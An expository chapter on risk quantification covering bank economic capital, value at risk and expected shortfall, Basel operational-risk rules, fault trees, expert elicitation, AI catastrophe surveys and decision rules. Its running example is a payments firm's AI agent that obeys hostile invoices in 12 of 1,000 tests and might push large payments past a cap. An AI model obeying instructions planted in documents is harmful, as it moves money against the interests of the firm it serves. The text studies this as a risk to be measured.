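Banks have gone furthest in adding their risks into one total. They calculate "economic capital", the amount that would cover their losses in all but the very worst years. Anette Mikes (2005), in *Enterprise risk management in action*, explains that the cut-off depends on the credit rating a bank wants. Firms with an AA rating had defaulted at a rate of 0.03% a year, so a bank that wanted this rating would hold enough capital to cover its losses in 99.97% of years. Switzerland's cantonal banks showed little interest in such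 calculations. They typically held twice the regulatory minimum, and Mikes thought they had little to gain from fine-tuning the amount.

### From single losses to a bad year

Expected losses can be added together whether or not the risks are linked. The payments firm expects to lose £100,000 a year to fraud and £400,000 to outages, or £500,000 in total. But it will almost never lose £500,000 in a year. In about four years out of five it has no outage and loses roughly £100,000, and in the others it loses at least £2 million. To see how bad a year could get, the board needs a loss distribution, which gives the chance of each possible annual total.

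An analyst can estimate the distribution of total annual losses by simulation. For each risk, she needs one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss. Suppose that frauds and outages occur independently at steady average rates, that fraud sizes vary around £250 with small ones the most common, and that every outage costs £2 million. A computer draws a number of frauds for one simulated year, draws a size for each, does the same for outages and adds up the losses. It repeats this for 100,000 simulated years, and the analyst sorts the totals from smallest to largest.

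Two measures summarise the worst totals in the list. The 99% value at risk is the loss the firm exceeds in only 1% of years, so here it is roughly the 1,000th worst total. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. The last column below shows how value at risk changes if the true rates of fraud and outages are at either end of the ranges that fit the firm's records.

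| Risk | Expected loss a year | 99% value at risk | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | £100,000 | £117,000 | £106,000 to £128,000 |
| Data-centre outage | £400,000 | £4 million | £2 million to £6 million |
| AI agent | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Total | £500,000 | £4.1 million | £2.1 million to £6.1 million |

The bottom row covers only two of the three risks, although it looks like a total for the whole firm. Lehman Brothers' daily figure had the same problem because it left out Archstone. Carpenter and colleagues use the same kind of model for AI catastrophes. Even the simplest version requires a distribution of loss sizes, which the firm doesn't have for its agent.

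The firm could guess instead. Its managers might imagine a failure that gets past the cap on the agent's payments and costs £10 million. Ninety days without an incident are equally compatible with a 0.5% and a 2% chance of this failure in a year.

| How the firm treats the agent | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | £4.1 million | £4.3 million |
| Assumes a 0.5% chance of losing £10 million | £4.1 million | £7.5 million |
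| Assumes a 2% chance of losing £10 million | £10.1 million | £10.9 million |

If the agent has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, it does not change value at risk, because the failure is rarer than one year in a hundred. That would hold even if the failure cost £20 million, although expected shortfall would then rise to £12.5 million. Expected shortfall is the better measure for a risk like this, but it is also more sensitive to the guesses.

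A board that adds up its departments' values at risk can also underestimate the total risk. If two departments each have an independent 0.8% chance of losing £10 million, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 1.6% chance of at least one such loss, so their combined value at risk is £10 million. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the departments' separate figures never add up to less than the combined figure. In this example, it is £8 million for each department and about £10.1 million for the two together.

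### Heavy tails and shared causes

The annual total for card fraud is steady because no single fraud affects it much. Other kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. In January 2008, for example, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on one trader's unauthorised positions.

Suppose every loss of some kind is at least £10,000, one in ten exceeds £100,000, one in a hundred exceeds £1 million, and so on. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is then (£10,000/*x*)^*a*, where *a* is 1. A higher exponent would give a thinner tail. In a year with 100 such losses, the chance that at least one exceeds £10 million is about 10%. If exactly one does, the other 99 add up to about £6.8 million on average, so the largest loss usually costs more than all the others combined.

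Even the average loss depends on events the firm has probably never seen. The average is about £79,000 if no loss can exceed £10 million, about £148,000 if the maximum is £10 billion, and infinite if there is no maximum. A few years of ordinary losses would look much the same in all three cases.

Links between risks matter most in bad years. Suppose the agent's £10 million failure has a 2% chance of happening each year. If it is independent of outages, both happen in the same year about once in 276 years, and the firm's 99% value at risk is £10.1 million. If the failure happens only when an outage disables the cap, both happen in the same year once in 50 years, and the value at risk is £12.1 million. The expected loss is £700,000 a year in both cases, so a board that looked only at expected losses would miss the difference.

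Analysts usually estimate the links between risks from ordinary years, when a shared cause may not have appeared. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, interviewed risk officers at several banks before and after the 2008 financial crisis. One investment bank had counted on some portfolios to offset losses in others, but found in the crisis that this protected it less than expected. Officers at another bank had learned that correlations rise in a crisis, and later set up a committee to look for links between the bank's risks.

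### The once-in-a-thousand-year loss

The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree common standards, built this kind of calculation into its Basel II rules in 2004. The rules required banks to hold capital against operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include fraud, outages and unauthorised transfers. A bank could set the amount with a simple formula, such as 15% of its gross income, or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA).

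The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a later edition of these rules, set a standard comparable to a 99.9% value at risk over one year, which is the loss a bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand. A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Ten years of data have about a 1% chance of including a year that bad (1 − 0.999^10), and five years have about half that chance. The bank also had to use losses at other banks, scenarios from experts, and information about its business and controls.

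The Committee let banks choose which distribution to use, and this freedom mattered a great deal. *Adios AMA*, published by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that when the Committee faced this choice in 2001, prescribing one method would have meant favouring it over several competitors. Suppose a bank has recorded 20 losses above £1 million in five years, or four a year, and their sizes follow the kind of heavy-tailed distribution described above. The year's largest loss then has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 4,000^(1/*a*) million pounds, the amount shown in the table.

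| Exponent *a* | Basis | Once-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Lowest value compatible with the 20 losses | About £80 billion |
| 1.2 | Best estimate | About £1 billion |
| 1.5 | Also compatible with them | About £250 million |
| 1.78 | Highest value compatible with them | About £105 million |

Two banks with identical records could therefore defend figures of £1 billion and £250 million. The Committee acknowledged in its rules that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable for business lines with heavy tails and few losses, and it allowed banks to rely more on scenarios and information about controls in those lines. In practice, this meant that banks used judgement for the losses that most affected their figures.

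Banks also had to add their figures for different kinds of operational risk, unless they could convince their supervisor that their estimates of the correlations were sound. Adding is usually cautious because it assumes that all the bad years coincide. But it can also produce too low a total, as in the example of the two departments with a value at risk of zero.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

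In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed removing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives two reasons: the AMA was complex, and banks' modelling practices varied widely. The Committee's review had found that these problems made banks' capital calculations more variable and weakened confidence in the resulting ratios.

That is good evidence that the figures were not comparable, but it doesn't show that banks manipulated them. A bank had an obvious reason to prefer a model that required less capital. However, an outsider who saw it choose an exponent of 1.5 over 1.2 could not tell whether it was saving money or making an honest judgement. Risk.net's *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller* reports a different complaint from American banks, that the AMA gave national regulators too much flexibility. An official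 at one regulator told Risk.net that modelling was still the best way to capture operational risk.

Banks warned that the change would discourage investment in modelling and make the world riskier. But Ames, in *Bank capital for operational risk*, argued that capital rules should be simpler and more stable until people understood operational risks better. Ames's position is more convincing for a legal minimum, because supervisors have to apply that minimum to many banks and the data could not show which model was right.

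The Committee agreed the final replacement in December 2017. It starts with a charge of 12% to 18% on a measure of the bank's income, with higher rates for larger amounts. It then multiplies this charge by a factor based on the bank's average annual losses over ten years:

factor = ln(*e* − 1 + (15 × average annual loss ÷ income charge)^0.8)

If a bank has an income charge of €270 million and average losses of €18 million a year, the factor is 1 and the bank holds €270 million. If its losses double, the factor rises to 1.24 and the bank holds about €335 million. Regulators can also set the factor to 1 for every bank in their country, which removes the effect of past losses. Capital requirements therefore still differ between countries, but outsiders can see why in the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, which lists the countries that count past losses. It is published by ORX, an association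 of financial firms that share data on operational risk.

The formula does not estimate rare losses. If a bank gave an AI agent access to its customers' accounts, its required capital would stay the same until its income or losses changed, unless its supervisor added a separate charge. Under the old models, the bank could at least have included a scenario for the agent, though it would have had to guess the scenario's probability.

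The new rules were due to take effect in the European Union in January 2025. Risk managers expected to keep their models for other purposes, according to Risk.net's *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) reports that many banks saw a chance to adapt their models to day-to-day risk management. A bank can learn from a model without relying on its 99.9% figure, for example by finding out which assumptions change the result most.

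### Two ways of using the figures

How much a bank relies on its models depends partly on its risk managers' attitudes. Mikes's *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009) compares two large banks, under the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank. It draws on fieldwork between 2001 and 2005 that included 75 interviews.

Fraser's risk officers measured their progress by how much of the bank's risk they had quantified. They combined market, credit and operational risks into economic capital, allocated it to each business unit and used the result in setting pay. Mikes calls this "quantitative enthusiasm". When a new model assigned much more capital to the bank's fastest-growing and most profitable unit, the unit's own experts attacked the method and accused its designer of a vendetta. After a two-year dispute, the designer and his team left. His successor, who came from the same unit, produced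 a method that raised every division's allocation, but none drastically. All sides approved it in November 2002. The final allocation reflected bargaining as much as statistics, but the bank still used it to judge performance.

Goethebank also calculated economic capital, but its officers treated the figures as signs of a trend and relied more on discussion. Mikes calls this attitude "quantitative scepticism". In one division, risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that they could not quantify. The director of operational risk saw little point in calculating a figure that would be "for sure completely wrong" when a loss occurred.

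The sceptics had reason to be careful. In her earlier paper, where Goethebank appears as BWT, Mikes describes a new method for measuring the risk of the bank's hedge-fund products. It gave a value at risk of about 10 million, where the old method had given 20 million (she disguised the amounts). Traders were delighted. The head of market risk thought the new method was better but worried that it left out huge risks.

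Scepticism did not protect the bank from large losses, however, and a figure that everyone treats as merely indicative is easier to ignore when it is right. The bank's chief risk officer said that senior managers and the board had known about the position behind its heavy losses in 2002, but had not acted, or not fast enough. During that year's crisis among European insurers, the economic capital team also noticed a worsening trend in the insurance division's shares, but managers took corrective action only after the losses appeared in the accounts.

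Mikes later conducted 53 interviews at five more banks and found both attitudes there. Seven banks are too few to show which attitude leads to smaller losses, and banks that differ in their use of models also differ in what they lend and trade. Bellora-Bienengräber, Harten and Meyer (2022), in *The effectiveness of risk assessments in risk workshops*, used a computer simulation to study sceptical groups. They found that letting worried participants share information first helped the group to recognise high risks but made it worse at recognising low ones. The simulated participants had no hidden motives, unlike the managers in Fraser's dispute.

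One chief risk officer in Mikes's later interviews calculated economic capital for market and credit risks but refused to include operational risk. He compared measuring operational risk to measuring road safety by counting deaths. During the financial crisis he also used a simpler method, a list he received every morning of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. He accepted that some of the numbers might be wrong, because checked figures would have arrived months later.

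The payments firm could give its board a similar list beside the £4.1 million total for fraud and outages. The list might include a £4 million loss from two outages in one year and a £10 million loss from an agent failure that gets past the cap. If the firm has £10 million of capital, the agent failure would use up all of it, and the directors can see this without agreeing on how likely the failure is.

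## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

The payments firm's directors need some idea of how likely a £10 million failure by its AI agent is before they decide how much to spend on preventing it, but no such failure has happened. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have long faced the same difficulty. They break a disaster into smaller events, some of which have happened before, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results.

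### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If two such causes are independent, the chance of at least one is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), where subtracting the last term avoids double-counting the cases in which both occur.

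Suppose the agent can lose £10 million only if it attempts a series of huge payments, the cap is not working and nobody notices in time. The cap might have a software fault, or a manager might have switched it off to clear a backlog. An engineer makes these guesses:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts the payments | 20% in a year |
| The cap has a software fault | 5% |
| A manager has switched the cap off | 4% |
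| Nobody notices in time | 30% |

The chance that the cap is not working is 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.002, or 8.8%. The chance of the disaster is then 0.2 × 0.088 × 0.3, or about 0.5% a year.

An event tree starts from a first event, here the agent's attempt, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

| Cap | Staff | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | – | 18.2% | Up to £20,000 |
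| Fails | Notice in time | 1.2% | Perhaps £500,000 |
| Fails | Do not notice | 0.5% | £10 million |

The firm should see the outcome in the first row about once every five or six years, so it can start checking part of the tree long before a disaster.

Both trees assume that staff are equally likely to notice the payments no matter why the cap failed. But if a manager switched it off to clear a backlog, the staff are probably too busy to check transfers. If they always miss the payments in that case, the chance of the disaster doubles to 1.1%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links.

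Breaking an event into smaller steps makes estimation easier, but the analyst then has to name every route to the disaster. Murray and colleagues give the example of a government's hackers trying to enter a network. An expert estimating their overall chance of success can draw on experience of how such attempts end, including by routes that nobody has listed. An estimate based only on particular routes leaves out the others and will tend to be too low.

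### How errors multiply

Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and experts can say only that each has a probability between 10% and 50%. The probability of the disaster could then be anywhere from 0.01% (0.1^4) to 6.25% (0.5^4). A fivefold range for each step becomes a 625-fold range for the disaster.

If the errors are unrelated, this range is too wide, because estimates that are too low at some steps will often be partly cancelled by estimates that are too high at others. An analyst can account for this with a simulation that draws a value for each of the four steps, multiplies them, and repeats the process thousands of times. The table assumes that a step's probability is as likely to be between 10% and 20% as between 20% and 40%.

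| Errors at the four steps | Middle 90% of results | Top of range ÷ bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.05% to 1.2% | About 22 | 0.4% |
| All high or all low together | 0.01% to 4.5% | About 330 | 1.0% |

Simulation therefore narrows the range a great deal only if the errors are unrelated, but they often have a common source. The same experts may estimate every step, or every step may depend on how capable the next AI model turns out to be. An analyst who wrongly treats the errors as unrelated will report a range that is much too narrow and an average that is less than half what it should be.

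A bias that all the experts share is worse, because the simulation doesn't reveal it. If everyone's estimate is half the true value at each of the four steps, the result will be a sixteenth of the true probability. Consulting more experts with the same bias would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Testing and combining experts

In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to weight experts by their performance on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value or above the highest.

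Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The figures below assume that the misses fall equally above and below the expert's ranges, and that the true values inside the ranges fall equally above and below the expert's middle value.

| True answers outside the expert's ranges | Calibration score |
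|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

A second score rewards narrow ranges. Cooke multiplies it by the calibration score to get each expert's weight, and can drop anyone whose calibration is too poor. An expert whose ranges miss half the answers has almost no influence, however eminent they are. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and then predicting the answers to the rest. In most of the studies, weighting the experts by performance did better than weighting them equally.

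The test questions need known answers, so they can't be about events that have never happened. The payments firm could ask its experts how many hostile invoices other firms received last year. Experts who score well know how far to trust their own knowledge of such attacks, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a future agent will get past the cap.

Murray and colleagues use a different procedure, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking experts to state their confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. The group then discusses the answers, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines the second estimates.

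Discussion can reveal that experts have been answering different questions, as the three managers did when they rated the agent on a risk matrix. But a persuasive speaker can talk the whole group into the same mistake, and the experts' second estimates will then agree more closely without being more accurate.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. His team estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought its accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

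The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers cited limited data, human behaviour in accidents and failures with a shared cause. They also criticised a shortcut that Rasmussen's team had used for shared causes. Two pumps that each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing will both fail one time in a million if they are independent, and one time in 1,000 if they always fail together. The shortcut takes the geometric mean of these two probabilities, about one in 32,000, although nothing known about the pumps supports that figure.

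In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so under the study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any meltdown by that point was below 5%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong. The study's account of how accidents happen was more useful. It had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and the accident involved both. A valve stuck open, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread what was happening. The Lewis group had also praised the trees themselves and wanted the Commission to use them more.

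The Space Shuttle is a better test because it flew often enough to produce a record. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about one in 100, mostly from engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. One manager first wrote "cannot quantify" about the engines' reliability and gave the figure of one in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him.

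| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About one in a million |

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights, though two losses are compatible with any constant rate from about one in 560 to one in 19. The managers were almost certainly too optimistic. In 2011, NASA analysts used a much fuller risk model and concluded that the earliest flights had carried a risk of around one in ten, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about those flights.

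A crude comparison with earlier rockets would have helped the managers. Feynman reported that a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about one in 24. The officer thought that special care might bring the rate down to one in 100. NASA needed strong evidence to claim that its own rocket was 4,000 times safer, even though the earlier ones were inspected less carefully and carried no crew. The payments firm can likewise compare its agent with other new payment software. If its fault tree implies that the agent is thousands of times safer, the firm should look for a missing branch before trusting the result.

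### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted attacks

In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published a method for applying these techniques to AI, and nine models of cyber attacks that criminals or governments might carry out using AI.

| Step | What SaferAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine of the many possibilities |
| 2. Break them down | Split each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage |
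| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Used past incidents and published statistics, which a security expert reviewed |
| 4. Choose indicators | Picked two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, that measure what an AI system can do |
| 5. Estimate AI's effect | Asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Simulated the expected annual loss |

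The factors multiply, so modest changes in several of them can greatly change the expected loss. If 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage each time they succeed, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected loss rises to about $101 million a year.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 security experts to make the estimates for step 5, and nine agreed. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang locks the files of a small or medium-sized company and demands a ransom. A full set from each expert would be 50 estimates, with reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model they prompted to answer as five different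 security experts.

On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' figures, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were combined, the humans' increase in total risk was much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large. The model may have underestimated the risk or the humans may have overestimated it, and no loss records exist that could show which.

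The human experts and the language model both made visible mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently ignoring the starting figure. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI system was. The language model sometimes predicted less danger from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, although it had been told that this system could do everything the weaker one could.

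In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices. The estimates rose again for AI systems able to solve all the benchmark tasks. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and spying by governments, the estimated risk fell with the 2025 systems. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers.

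Part of that fall came from the averaging formula. For quantities, the researchers calculated the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the values without AI are 1, 10 and 100, the average is 23.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but lowers the highest to 20, the average drops to about 10. The language model often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the calculated risk could fall even when the most likely value had not.

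The simulated results also vary more than the published error bars suggest, because the bars cover only the middle half of the results. For the human experts, a few very high results pulled the average increase above the top of the error bar. The spread grew in almost every scenario as the assumed AI system became more capable.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and they are right, because nobody has yet been able to check the figures against events. In one small test of its reviewers, described in the method paper, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a security expert, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the numbers carefully, but it does not show that the other nine were correct.

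Even a good record of future losses would be hard to interpret. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system and leave out most of what defenders might do in response. If losses rise less than predicted, the estimates may have been too high, or companies may have improved their security. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list validation among the open questions in AI risk modelling. They also ask how finely to divide a scenario, how many scenarios would cover the important risks, how to keep track of assumptions as AI changes, and who should build and check the models. More data would help with some of these questions, but others require people to agree on concepts or set up institutions.

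Until then, the models are more useful for finding where experts disagree than for setting a limit. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" can discover that they agree on the chance of a successful attack but disagree about the number of gangs, and then look for evidence about that number.

### Specialists and forecasters

A larger group of experts has estimated AI risks without building a tree for each. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025, in three rounds between which the specialists saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths,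 more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, existing practices (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

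The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations continued their existing practices. Even with safeguards, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average answer, not how widely the experts' answers varied. If 50 of 100 experts said 2% and the other 50 said 40%, the average would be 21%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 25%, even though no expert gave an answer near that range. Saeri and colleagues say that the specialists disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

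The percentages also can't be added. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they all came from the same event, it would be 10%. The survey had no question about this combined probability. A health ministry also can't infer from a figure of 20% how many people might die, because a $100 billion loss without any deaths would count too.

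People with good forecasting records have given much lower figures for more extreme events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) debated for several months. These were their median estimates for AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
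|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |

These figures don't contradict the 2025 survey, because their threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the survey's was one million. But both groups in the tournament answered the same questions, and the specialists' estimate for the period to 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'.

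Specialists and superforecasters may both be biased. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within a year or two, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

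The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of debate. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups had moved only slightly, and they expected few events before 2030 to bring their estimates much closer.

The average of such figures depends heavily on the method used. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is 1.5%. It is often better to work out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent one in ten catastrophes that each cost $100 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of a catastrophe is higher than the safeguard's cost divided by $10 billion.

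| Cost of the safeguard | Probability at which it pays for itself | Adviser who says 20% | Adviser who says 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.05% | Buy | Buy |
| $500 million | 5% | Buy | Don't buy |
| $3 billion | 30% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The advisers' disagreement affects only the second decision. The choice of average would determine that decision, because one average (10%) is above the threshold and the other (1.5%) is below it. A risk committee that received only one average would not know that the choice mattered, so it should ask for the individual estimates.

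### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to price invented scenarios of AI catastrophe. They divide catastrophes into those no one has imagined, those imagined but not yet observed, and those already observed. Each round of scenario writing moves some catastrophes from the first group to the second, and the underwriters' estimates then let decision-makers take them into account. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out the first two groups.

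Carpenter and colleagues argue that the people who write scenarios should work independently of those who price them. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid is poorly placed to judge how likely it is, because each added condition makes the story less probable even though the detail makes it more convincing. Underwriters might also discourage writers from inventing scenarios that are hard to price. Separate teams can reduce needless alarm too, because underwriters should assign a low probability to a frightening scenario that requires six unlikely steps.

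The proposal would give a board more useful information than a blank register entry, but the underwriters would have no more claims data than anyone else. Their training in pricing may help them be consistent, but it doesn't make them accurate about events without precedent. They could also share a bias, as Rasmussen's engineers or NASA's managers could.

Insurers have been wary of covering this kind of risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026.

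Besides lacking probabilities, insurers face the risk of many claims arriving at once, and they might refuse to sell cover for this reason even if they knew the exact probability of a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay £100 million a year and will almost never pay more than £135 million. If all the companies use the same AI model and one fault affects them together, the average is still £100 million a year, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes £10 billion.

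Some insurers do cover AI when they can measure its performance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses if an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer can assess such a system before selling the policy and compare later results with that assessment. The payments firm might be able to buy similar cover for losses if its agent obeys hostile invoices more often than it did in testing, when it obeyed 12 in 1,000. The firm should also check whether its general liability policy still covers the agent.

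## Choosing without agreed probabilities

A board often has to act before anyone can settle how likely a disaster is. Some decision rules for this situation use no probabilities, and others require knowing only whether a probability is above or below a certain level. People who use these rules often speak of "deep uncertainty", in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so it fits this description fairly well.

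### One decision under three rules

Suppose a large American payments company wants to offer its customers an AI agent like the payments firm's. It can launch the agent fully, launch it with spending limits, or delay. The agent might prove reliable, costly (it makes many small errors) or catastrophic. The analysts agree on the payoffs below, in millions of dollars, but not on the probability of each outcome.

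| Option | Reliable | Costly | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Limited launch | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Delay | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the company compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are losses of $1,000 million, $100 million and $10 million, so the company delays, which would lose it at most $10 million.

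Another rule, minimax regret, is usually credited to Leonard Savage, who later derived probabilities from people's choices. Regret is how much less an option earns than the best option would have earned in the same case. If the agent is reliable, for example, a company that delayed loses $10 million when it could have made $100 million, so its regret is $110 million.

| Option | Regret if reliable | Regret if costly | Regret if catastrophic | Greatest regret |
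|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 0 | 70 | 990 | 990 |
| Limited launch | 40 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Delay | 110 | 30 | 0 | 110 |

The company picks the option with the smallest figure in the last column, which is limited launch.

If the company instead accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of the costly case, it can compare expected values: $83.9 million for full launch, $55.8 million for limited launch and −$10 million for delay. It would then choose full launch, so the three rules lead to three different choices from the same payoffs.

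If analysts treat the three cases as equally likely, the best option can depend on how they divide the cases. With three cases, limited launch has the best average, −$6.7 million against −$10 million for delay. If the analysts split the catastrophic case into a mass theft and a data leak, each with the original payoffs, the average for limited launch falls to −$30 million and delay becomes the best option, even though they have learned nothing new about the agent.

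Minimax regret has a weakness too, because adding an option the company rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a director suggests giving up on agents and selling fraud protection to rivals' customers, which would pay −$50 million, −$20 million and $30 million in the three cases. The plan's greatest regret is $150 million, so the company rejects it. But the plan raises the best possible result in the catastrophic case from −$10 million to $30 million, which raises the greatest regret for limited launch to $130 million. Delay stays at $110 million and replaces limited launch as the choice.

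### Is it above 3%?

Nobody at the company can defend the 0.1% figure, but the analysts can look for the break-even point, as with the safeguards against a $100 billion catastrophe. Call the chance of catastrophe *p* and keep the costly case at 10%, so that the chance of a reliable agent is 0.9 − *p*. The expected values are:

- Full launch: 100 × (0.9 − *p*) − 50 × 0.1 − 1,000*p* = 85 − 1,100*p*
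- Limited launch: 60 × (0.9 − *p*) + 20 × 0.1 − 100*p* = 56 − 160*p*

Full and limited launch are equal when 29 = 940*p*, so full launch is better only while *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is below about 3.1%. Limited launch remains better than delay until *p* reaches about 41%.

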